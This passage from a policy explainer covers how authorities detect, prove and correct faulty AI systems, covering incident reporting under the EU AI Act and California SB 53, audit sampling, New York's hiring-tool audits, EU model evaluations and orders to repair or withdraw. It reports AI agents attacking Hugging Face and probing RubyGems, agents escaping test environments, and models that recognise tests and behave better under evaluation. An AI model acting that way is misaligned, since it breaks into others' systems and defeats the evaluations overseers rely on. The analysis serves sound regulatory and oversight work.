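The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures. It must also inform the bodies that protect fundamental rights and notify the Commission of the incident, whether or not it acts. If the company uses all of its 15 days and the authority all of its seven, the product can run for 22 days after the company learned of the incident, wrongly refusing about 300 people at a rate of twenty each working day.

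(The route is different for medical devices. Article 73 requires reports about them only when fundamental rights are at stake, because device law already has its own reporting system for deaths and injuries.)

### Who notices first

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for signs of such monitoring in real failures. They took the 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, and kept those from 2020 to 2026. Removing deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes left 480 incidents. They used software to search the reports for words and other data suggesting that a company had monitored its system, reported the incident or taken the system out of use, and compared the results with nine provisions of the AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary US framework.

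Internal monitoring had detected only 24 of the 480 incidents, or 5 per cent. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases revealed the others. The team found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 describes in 77.1 per cent of incidents, and no evidence of a report in 82.9 per cent of those it considered reportable. Once failures had become public, 57.5 per cent of incidents led to some form of recall, suspension or removal, though mostly after the harm had occurred and under outside pressure.

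These figures don't show that 77.1 per cent of the companies broke the law. Article 72 did not yet apply to any of them, and some of the incidents happened four years before the Act existed. Even a company that complied fully might leave no public trace, because its monitoring plan is part of technical documentation that only authorities can demand. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that missing documents can reflect limited reporting as well as a real failure. Yet they classify missing monitoring evidence as non-compliance with the AI Act, while under data protection law they classify 92.2 per cent of the relevant incidents as undecided for lack of evidence.

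A related problem with the 5 per cent figure, which the researchers also raise, is that faults a company finds and fixes quietly never enter the database. If companies had caught 1,000 faults themselves and kept all but 24 of them out of the news, the database would look the same, although internal monitoring would have found 69 per cent of all the faults. The sample shows that outsiders usually noticed first when a failure became public, but not how often companies notice faults themselves.

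The study's most striking comparison is weaker still. It rates 87.5 per cent of internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant with Article 72, against 5.3 per cent of the others, and suggests that monitoring may be the most valuable single improvement. But the coding counted how an incident was detected as one sign of monitoring, so much of the gap follows from the definition. An authority would learn more by asking a sample of providers for their monitoring plans and logs, which it could do without waiting for an incident.

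### What the first months produced

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, but nobody outside the state government can tell how many incident reports have been filed. The first public summaries are due in 2027 and will be anonymised, according to the security company ObjectSecurity. Most of what is known comes from a legislative hearing on 10 August. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the July attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

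According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries could alert officials before anything goes wrong, but each developer writes its own and the public doesn't see them.

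The EU's record is more informative because journalists asked about particular incidents. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack but did not report that its agents had turned a German-language website into an improvised message board. It also did not file a report on RubyGems, an online software registry that its agents targeted in May. Independent security researchers revealed the RubyGems case in September, alleging that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm the allegation and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information.

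The Act requires reports only of "serious" incidents, and Euractiv notes that it doesn't make clear how serious they must be. OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly, so the fact that it reported only one of the three incidents isn't evidence that it breached the Act twice. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The AI Office was in contact with OpenAI about the RubyGems incident anyway, but only after outsiders had detected it.

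### Harms below the threshold

A company can lawfully stay silent about events that are not individually serious enough to report. These can include near misses, which are dangerous failures that happen to hurt nobody. Under SB 53, even a loss of control that reaches thousands of computers may not be reportable if it injures nobody. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Some limit is sensible, since an office that receives ten thousand trivial reports may overlook the important one. But near misses give warning without anyone being hurt, and a short form for them, separate from the full incident report, would let officials see patterns without investigating every entry.

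Harm can also be too spread out to notice. If a chatbot with 100 million users gives dangerous medical advice to one in 100,000, a thousand people receive it, but each sees only one bad answer. The chatbot is probably not a high-risk system, so Article 73 would not apply even if one of them died. EU medical device law partly addresses this problem through trend reporting, which requires manufacturers to report a significant increase in the frequency or severity of incidents that would not be reportable individually. Under the same rule for AI, the jump from 2 to 30 per cent in the welfare example would have to be reported, and nobody would need to decide whether a refused claim breaches a fundamental right.

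Members of the public can report problems through California's portal, and users can submit complaints to the AI Office through its complaint tool, but only about systems whose providers it supervises. The Office also has a channel for downstream providers, the firms that build products on someone else's model. These firms may be the most useful informants, because a firm with ten thousand customers can spot a pattern that no single customer could. They may also hesitate to report a supplier they depend on, which is presumably one reason the European Commission promises confidentiality in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

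### Causes that are hard to attribute

Article 73 also depends on somebody being able to connect the harm to the system. When an overworked caseworker follows a wrong flag from the system, the agency may blame the caseworker and never tell the software company. When an agent attacks a website, the victim may not know whose agent it is, as Hugging Face at first did not. The developer may have the logs but no reason to search them. In the RubyGems case, OpenAI and the researchers disagreed about what the agents had been trying to do.

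The EU's drafters dealt with this by requiring a report when there is only a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link or, after a death, only a suspicion of one. A provider still has some reason not to look too closely, because its duty to report immediately depends on what it has concluded. The outer limit of 15 days is harder to avoid, since it runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident.

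NHTSA's order requires a company to report a serious crash if the automation was in use within the 30 seconds before impact, whatever the cause, even if another driver ran a red light. The reports therefore include many crashes that the software did not cause, so they are not a list of software failures. But companies can't hold back a report while they argue about blame, and investigators can compare crashes that seem unrelated to the software when viewed individually.

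A similar trigger for AI agents might be any entry into another organisation's systems without permission, regardless of what the agent was trying to do or whether anyone was hurt. That would have covered the Hugging Face attack, but it would have covered RubyGems only if the agents had got in, so attempts would need a separate trigger. The rule would also depend on monitoring, because it would work only if developers kept logs of their agents' actions and checked them.

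### The cost of coming forward

Companies also have reason to fear what follows a report. OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack and published its own account, and within four months authorities on two continents had demanded documents and California had sued. The authorities had good grounds for all of this, but the example may discourage other companies from reporting.

Suppose reporting an incident costs a company $40 million in legal fees and lost customers. Concealing it costs $200 million if the truth comes out, and the chance of that is 10 per cent. Concealment then has an expected cost of $20 million, half the cost of reporting. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would add only $100,000 to that, and New York's $3 million maximum for repeat violations would add only $300,000.

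A safe harbour protects a company from some of the consequences of reporting, so the company has less reason to stay silent. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential safety reports from US pilots and others in aviation. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The EU has so far offered AI companies much less protection. According to act legal, a report on a general-purpose model does not count as an admission of wrongdoing, but the AI Office can still follow up with a fine.

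Critics of safe harbours worry that a company could gain immunity for reckless conduct simply by reporting it. That could happen if the protection covers the conduct itself. The risk is much smaller if the authority waives only part of the fine, keeps its power to order a repair, and excludes reports made after a journalist has contacted the company. An authority that mainly wants the system corrected loses little under these terms.

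Whistleblowers make concealment riskier. If a channel for employees raised the chance of exposure from 10 to 25 per cent, the expected cost of hiding the incident would rise to $50 million and reporting would be the cheaper choice. The AI Office has a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI providers. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law's strongest protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the legislature dropped contractors from it. An engineer on another team who finds the logs of an escaped agent may therefore have to rely on California's general employment law.

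All of these channels also need people to read what comes in. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies from OpenAI to DeepSeek. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, count how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Sorting is difficult because the most urgent reports tend to be the least complete. SB 53 requires little more than the nature and date of an incident and whether it involved the use of a frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). An official can use that information to decide whom to contact, but not to work out what is wrong with the model.

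## Proving the problem through audits and model evaluations

An incident report gives officials a reason to investigate, but the company may dispute it, so an order needs evidence that can withstand a challenge. An audit can provide that evidence. Someone outside the team that built the system examines the system or company against stated criteria. The audit can establish whether one version met those criteria in the cases examined, but not that the system is safe in general. An auditor who measures the accuracy of the welfare agency's screening product in March may learn nothing about how it treats ethnic minorities, and little about the version released in April.

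### Four kinds of audit

People use the word for at least four kinds of work, which need different access and give an authority different grounds for acting.

| Kind | Access needed | What it can find | Can the finding support an order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of documents and processes | Files, policies, staff to interview | A missing document, or a promised procedure that nobody followed | Yes, where the law requires the document or procedure; it doesn't prove that the system behaves badly |
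| Conformity assessment before sale | Technical file, quality management records, test results, sometimes the product | Whether the product met the legal requirements on the day of the assessment | Seldom alone; a failed assessment should stop the sale, and the file may serve as evidence later |
| Test of behaviour | The running system, with permission to put many cases through it | An error rate, or a harmful output that others can reproduce | Yes, if the result misses a level that the law sets or the provider declared; otherwise the authority must argue that the level is too low |
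| Investigation after an incident | Logs, earlier versions, the people involved | What happened and, with luck, why | Yes, if it shows a breach or a continuing danger, though it covers only that incident |

Conformity assessment is an audit only in a loose sense, because the provider usually does it alone. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a company that sells screening software to a welfare agency checks and signs off on its own file. The Act requires an outside body mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed one, such as many medical devices. A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", but if the company considers an update minor, nobody assesses the new version, even if it flags small clinics. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, which is a poor assumption for agents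 that adapt as they work.

In the welfare case, a behaviour test would give the official most of the evidence she needs if it found a wrong-flag rate of 30 per cent, against the declared 2 per cent. That would show a breach but not its cause, which she needs to know to decide who must repair what. The company may blame forged certificates or careless staff.

An investigator could test whether the update is at fault. She collects 500 claims from small clinics, has the doctors confirm that every certificate is genuine, and runs all the claims through the versions from before and after the update. If the old version flags 10 claims and the new one flags 150, neither forgery nor careless caseworkers can explain the difference, because both versions processed the same genuine certificates and no caseworkers took part.

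This works only if someone kept the old version. The Act will also require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, so if a pattern of complaints takes eight months to emerge, the first logs may be gone. Article 74 gives national authorities full access to the provider's documentation and its training and testing data. They can demand source code only when they need it to assess conformity and other checks have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Authorities without such powers depend on what the company hands over, a problem that California's attorney general describes in his suit against OpenAI.

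### How many tests are enough

A small test can prove a common fault. If the official tests 100 valid claims from small clinics, they should expect about two flags at the declared error rate and about thirty at the suspected rate. At the declared rate, the chance of ten or more flags is below one in 10,000, so even a result well below thirty would be hard for the company to reconcile with that rate.

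Rare faults are much harder to detect. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 uses, an auditor who runs 1,000 random tests has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the fault (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905). The auditor would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

As a rule of thumb, the number of random tests needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fault is three divided by the fault rate. If an auditor finds no faults in 1,000 random tests, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000. A chatbot with a fault rate of one in 10,000 would probably pass that audit, but if it answers a million questions a day, it will give about 100 dangerous answers daily.

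Observing a fault once proves that it exists but gives little indication of how often it occurs. Estimating the rate to within about 20 per cent takes roughly 100 observations of the fault, which means a million tests if it occurs once in 10,000 answers. A computer can generate that many answers, but somebody has to judge them, and an expert who spends two minutes on each needs 1,000 hours to judge 30,000. The auditor could use another model to judge them, but if that model wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, it will produce about 30 false alarms in those 30,000 answers alongside about three real faults, and a person must then sort them.

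Auditors can find problems faster by looking where they expect them. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, and a skilled tester may find in an hour what random questions would miss for weeks. Red-teaming results are weak evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use, and the provider can object that no real customer would ask such questions. That objection is reasonable if the dispute is about an average error rate, but not if the model has given usable instructions for a chemical weapon, because someone who wanted to build one would keep trying.

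Random tests can miss a fault if the sample doesn't resemble real use. An auditor who draws every test claim from large hospitals could run 30,000 tests of the screening product and never find the fault.

### What the AI Office can demand

For general-purpose models, the AI Office can start by requesting documents. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may request the documentation that the Act obliges a provider to keep, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. A company's lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains responsible for their answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have already received formal requests for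 information.

The next step is to test the model itself, and the European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for doing so. The AI Office may evaluate a model to assess the provider's compliance if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In either case, the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

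The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. Under these rules, the Commission can demand far more access than a customer has. A customer usually reaches a model through an application programming interface (API), which accepts questions and returns answers, often with the worst answers filtered out. The Commission can also demand the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the computers that host the model, and the means to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. This access may match or exceed that of the provider's own employees.

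The Commission can set minimum speeds and volumes for the evaluators' connection. Without that power, a provider could limit evaluators to 100 questions a day, and 30,000 tests would take 300 days. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, so the provider can't collect the test questions and train the model to answer them well.

Before August 2026 the Commission had to rely on persuasion. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told the outlet that refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation is now "finable on its own". A company that obstructs an investigation in these ways can therefore be fined even if nobody can prove the underlying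 breach.

The evidence must also hold up when the provider challenges it. Before the Commission imposes a fine, it must send the provider preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for written observations and, on request, give it access to the case file, subject to protection for business secrets. The provider's outside experts may examine the evaluation in detail. Evaluators therefore need to keep a record of the exact model version, settings, questions and answers, because a model can give different answers to the same question. In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures on a *prima facie* finding, meaning that the evidence points to an infringement but has not yet been tested in full proceedings.

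Model evaluation would probably contribute little to a case like the attack on Hugging Face. A test might confirm that OpenAI's models are good at hacking, which nobody disputes. Whether OpenAI assessed and mitigated the risk depends on what its staff knew, planned and monitored, and the Office would use Article 91 to seek evidence of this in risk assessments, logs and messages. Outside evaluators are also scarce. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the pool of those qualified to assess the most advanced models as even smaller than the Office's own small unit for such models.

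### Systems that behave differently under test

The sampling calculation assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Recent models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, so a test that finds no problems may show only how a model behaves when it detects that it is being tested.

A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them can greatly reduce the chance of finding a fault. If a fault appears once in 100 real uses, 300 random tests would normally reveal it with about 95 per cent probability. If the model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, only 30 of the 300 can reveal the fault, and the chance of missing it rises from 5 to 74 per cent. If the model recognises every test, running more of them doesn't help. Test recognition weakens a bad result less than a good one, although a provider may argue that the model took an artificial scenario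 for a game.

Volkswagen similarly programmed diesel cars to detect the official emissions test from signs such as speed, duration and steering wheel position, and to turn the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board, and Volkswagen admitted the scheme to US regulators in September 2015.

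People at Volkswagen devised that evasion. Investigators could look for the engineers who wrote the software and the managers who approved it, and the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017. A model may behave better under test without anyone having intended it. Training can produce this behavior without leaving an incriminating email or a line of code that an inspector could point to, and the provider may be as surprised as the authority. That makes punishment harder to justify, but an order to correct a product doesn't depend on intent.

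The West Virginia remedy of measuring the product in ordinary use also applies to AI systems. An authority could compare test results with a sample of real conversations, stripped of personal details, or replay real tasks instead of invented ones. Switching off the provider's logs wouldn't solve this problem, because the model may still recognise a test from the questions.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

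New York City's compulsory AI audits are the best documented. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls the city's Local Law 144 the most developed audit mandate in its survey of American and European law. Employers that use software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor examine it for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

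The audit centres on the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool advances 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 1,000 women, the rates are 20 and 12 per cent and the ratio for women is 0.6. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a convention called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144, however, sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.6, keep using the tool and still comply, so the city can't use the law to order a repair because of a low ratio. A federal agency or a rejected applicant might use the same ratio in a discrimination case.

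For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. These low counts prove very little about how many employers broke the law on hiring software, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law applies only if the software's score is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrides a conclusion that people reached by other means. Two companies can use identical software and have different duties, depending on how they describe their hiring process. When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

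An employer without a posted audit may have broken the law, may not use such software, or may use it in a way that falls outside the definition. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. The city could tell little more. According to *Null Compliance*, the law relied on complaints and gave the enforcing department no power to start its own investigations, yet applicants rarely know which software scored their application or how much weight the score carried.

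The audits that did appear were suspiciously favourable. Only nine of 386 published impact ratios fell below 0.8, yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fail that test. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the results. The clients' lawyers may have judged that a fine of up to $1,500 a day was a smaller risk than giving potential plaintiffs evidence.

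Later work also found problems in the reports themselves. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined all 116 audits the researchers could find up to November 2024, which included audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies. Many applicants had not stated their race or sex, and the paper shows that tools with acceptable ratios could fall below 0.8 once these applicants are counted. In a hypothetical case, a tool advances 200 of 1,000 men and 170 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.85. It also advances 20 of 400 applicants who didn't state their sex. If all 400 were women, the true ratio would be 0.68.

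Auditors had a lot of freedom too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave open how the auditor gets access to the software, what evidence to collect, how to interpret it, and whether to examine the software alone or the whole hiring decision. One way to limit this freedom is to write down the criteria before the audit starts. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) does this for the city's law and adds checks of governance and risk assessment to the required statistics.

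In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The city's reviewers had not used their own workbook or consulted the city's technology office. When the Comptroller's staff made test complaints to the city's hotline, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department responsible. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

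Better reviewers would have caught more faults in the published audits, but they would still have had no list of the employers that should have published one. A register of every hiring tool in use would do much to fill that gap, as would requiring a written explanation of why a tool falls outside the law. The AI Act takes the second approach. A provider that concludes a system in a listed field such as hiring isn't high-risk must document that assessment and give it to the authority on request.

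### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Local Law 144 bars auditors with a financial stake in the employer or the result, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who fails too many clients may lose business. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same conflict when AI developers pay those who evaluate their models, or buy other services from them. It also cites minimum conditions that outside evaluators have proposed for themselves, covering access to models, fees that depend on the outcome, and when an evaluator should step aside.

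So far, there is better evidence about audits from pollution control than from AI. *Null Compliance* cites several studies that found that regulated firms and outside auditors reported false data, including a 2013 paper by Esther Duflo and colleagues. They ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally hired their own auditors and the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

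The EU's rules for model evaluations partly protect the evaluator's independence, because the Commission appoints the expert. The Commission must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so a strict ban might exclude most of the people who know these models well, but a looser rule will let some experts evaluate providers they hope to work for soon afterward.

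The United States is about to try outside auditors on a voluntary basis. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House announced that each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. The planned controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The Hugging Face incident involved this kind of access.

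Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. An auditor who starts in December may have little to audit against until those internal standards arrive. The companies also said they would "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

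Professional auditors have complained about the missing rules. Avani Desai, chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commercial auditor makes a similar plea, arguing that careful auditors need protection from careless competitors who undercut them. Both work for firms that stand to gain from strict rules, but the point is sound because there are only six signatories, and an auditor who loses one loses a sixth of this market.

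The Accord is voluntary, so an adverse finding by one of these auditors wouldn't by itself let anyone order a correction. But if a company advertised its outside auditor and then kept the auditor away from the relevant systems, its public promise could still support a deception claim.

### Records and baselines

Even a limited audit leaves a dated record of what a company knew. If an auditor warns in March that agents could escape a test environment through its package installer, and agents do so in June, the company can't easily call the escape unforeseeable. Without the report, an authority would have to reconstruct the company's knowledge from old messages, if it could get them.

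Audits also establish a baseline. The official in the welfare case can show that 30 per cent is wrong largely because somebody had earlier measured 2 per cent and the provider had declared it. A hiring tool whose impact ratio falls from 0.95 to 0.82 in a year does not breach Local Law 144 and stays above the four-fifths line, but an authority can ask what changed. In New York that comparison is often impossible. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that employers and auditors overwrote old audits by posting new ones at the same web address, so the researchers had to make their own archive. A central archive would preserve the old audits at little cost to the city.

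The same records give companies a reason to avoid audits, as the unpublished reports in New York suggest. Requiring companies to file the full report confidentially with the authority would reduce that incentive, because competitors and claimants wouldn't automatically see it, though companies would still have to fear the authority itself. Officials could also check a favourable summary against the full report. A provider that answers a complaint with an audit that found no problems should have to show which version the auditor tested, on what cases and how many times.

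## Ordering a repair, a restriction or a withdrawal

Once an authority can prove that a system is faulty, it has to choose a measure. A repair keeps the system in use but may take months. A restriction works faster because it only requires disabling one use or excluding one group of users. Withdrawal and recall remove the danger most thoroughly, but they also end the system's benefits. In the welfare case, the official could have the software company restore the version from before the update, forbid the agency to use fraud flags on claims from small clinics, or take the product out of service. Restoring the old version looks best if the company kept it and it had no serious fault.

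### What companies must do unprompted

EU law expects companies to act before an authority orders them to. Article 20 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text, requires the provider of a non-compliant high-risk system to correct it at once. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes immediately, together with the deployer if the deployer reported the problem, and must tell the market surveillance authority what was wrong and what it has done about it. The authority therefore learns of repairs it didn't order, and can demand more if they seem inadequate.

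The repair may well look inadequate, because the provider chooses the corrective measure. The software company could raise the fraud threshold until the product flags only 2 per cent of valid claims from small clinics again. This would take an afternoon and end the complaints, but more forged certificates would get through everywhere, and the product would still wrongly treat a small clinic as a sign of fraud.

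The deployer can act even faster. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that a deployer must suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. The welfare agency could stop using the flags the same day, without waiting for the software company or the official. But the agency bought the product because its caseworkers had too many files, so it has a motive to doubt the evidence.

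Both duties take effect in December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models similarly promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its systemic risks are not acceptable. But, as Perez points out, each signatory decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable.

### An order under Article 79

When companies don't act, or don't do enough, national authorities can use the procedure in *Article 79*, which has five stages.

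1. The authority evaluates the system once it has sufficient reason to think that it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. It checks the system against all the Act's requirements and pays particular attention to vulnerable groups.
2. If the system fails, the authority orders the company to bring it into compliance, withdraw it or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which can be 15 working days at most, or less if other EU law on the product says so.
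3. If the company does not take adequate action in time, the authority prohibits or restricts the system on its national market, or has it withdrawn or recalled. These measures are provisional, and the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states.
4. The Commission and the other states' authorities have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's outright bans.
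5. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and authorities across the EU must restrict the system in their own markets without undue delay.

If somebody objects, the Commission must decide the dispute under Article 81 within six months of the original notification, or 60 days for a banned practice. If it finds the measure justified, every member state must act against the system; otherwise, the state that imposed the measure must lift it. Perez notes that an order against a compliant but dangerous system under Article 82 has a weaker effect, because the Commission's approval does not oblige other states to follow.

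Suppose the official finishes her evaluation of the screening product in 2028. She gives the company the usual ten working days to respond and the full 15 to comply. At twenty wrong refusals a working day, another 500 applicants lose their benefit during those five weeks. The Act sets no deadline for the evaluation itself. She can set a shorter deadline for compliance, and if the case is urgent she can also skip the response period.

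Providers can seldom retrain a model and test it properly within fifteen working days. The deadline therefore leads them to start with measures they can take at once, such as restoring an old version or switching off a function, and to make the lasting repair later. This order is probably right for the people affected.

The provider must also correct every copy it has made available in the EU, even though the order came from one country. But a company that fights the order can keep selling the product in the other member states for three months, or six if one of them objects, unless their authorities open their own cases.

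When an authority notifies other authorities of its measure, it has to say what kind of failure it found. The failure may be a deficiency in the technical standard itself. In that case the provider may have followed the standard faithfully, and an order against its product won't stop another company from repeating the fault.

Authorities can use this procedure before December 2027, because the Act's bans and its duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI already apply. But few authorities may be ready. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which body would serve as their single contact point for market surveillance, although the deadline was August 2025. National authorities also won't supervise some of the best-known products. As Christoph described the proposal in May, the Digital Omnibus gives the AI Office exclusive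 supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot from the company that trained the model behind it.

### General-purpose models and binding commitments

For the models themselves, Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply with its duties, mitigate a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These demands are formally "requests", but a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

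The Act's 2024 text sets uneven conditions for the three measures. The Commission can demand compliance only with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative. It can demand mitigation only if it has evaluated the model and has a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Restriction, withdrawal and recall, the harshest measures, need only be "necessary and appropriate".

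The attack on Hugging Face concerns OpenAI's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks under Article 55, which the first measure does not mention. The Commission would apparently have to evaluate a model before it could order better containment of test agents, although an evaluation would reveal little about containment. It could restrict sales of OpenAI's models without an evaluation, but that would hurt customers and leave the company's test environment unchanged.

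The Commission can avoid the problem by negotiating with the provider and accepting binding commitments instead of issuing an order. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle cases this way.

Commitments can come faster than an order and cover details that no outsider would know to ask for. But the company writes the first draft, and a promise to "strengthen safeguards" gives the AI Office almost nothing to check. The Office could check a promise that no agent will run overnight without a person watching, and that an outside expert will try to break the test environment every three months. Christoph expects providers to read vague early commitments as a sign that the Office wants to avoid confrontation.

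### Time to cure in Texas and Colorado

Some American states must let a company repair a violation before punishing it. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, requires the state's attorney general to send a written notice and wait 60 days before suing. If the company cures the violation in that time, documents how, and changes its internal policies to prevent a repeat, the attorney general can't sue. Otherwise, a court can order the company to stop and impose penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation and much more for each incurable one.

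This puts correction first for an honest company, which gets a precise description of the fault and two months to fix it, and has little reason to hide the fault from its lawyers. But because the first offence carries no penalty, a company can also wait for the notice before it looks for problems. A repair made near the end of the two months also does nothing for people the system harmed earlier in that period.

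The cure period also fits poorly with the rest of the Texas law. Most of the law's prohibitions cover systems built or used with the intention of causing harm, for example by discriminating unlawfully or encouraging suicide. A company that intended the harm has little need for two months to discover it, and an accidental fault like the one in the welfare product would probably not be a violation. Colorado's SB 26-189, which regulates automated tools in decisions such as hiring and lending, also has a notice-and-cure period, but it makes more sense there because faults in such tools are usually unintended.

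### Stop powers in China, South Korea and Vietnam

The three Asian countries differ mainly in what has to go wrong before an authority can step in. The table compares their powers with the EU's, based on Perez's reading of the statutes.

| Law | What triggers the power | What the authority can require |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 79 | A finding that a risky system breaks the Act | Repair, withdrawal or recall; after that, a national ban or restriction |
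| EU, Article 93 | Breach of some duties for general-purpose models, or a systemic risk | Compliance, mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| China, 2023 measures on generative AI | The provider refuses to correct a violation, or the circumstances are serious | Suspension of the service |
| China, 2026 measures on human-like AI services | The provider refuses to correct a violation | An end to the service; regulators can suspend new registrations sooner |
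| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | Emergency shutdown, unless the company has good cause to refuse |
| South Korea, Framework Act on AI | A finding that a company breached its safety duties | An end to the violation, or its correction |
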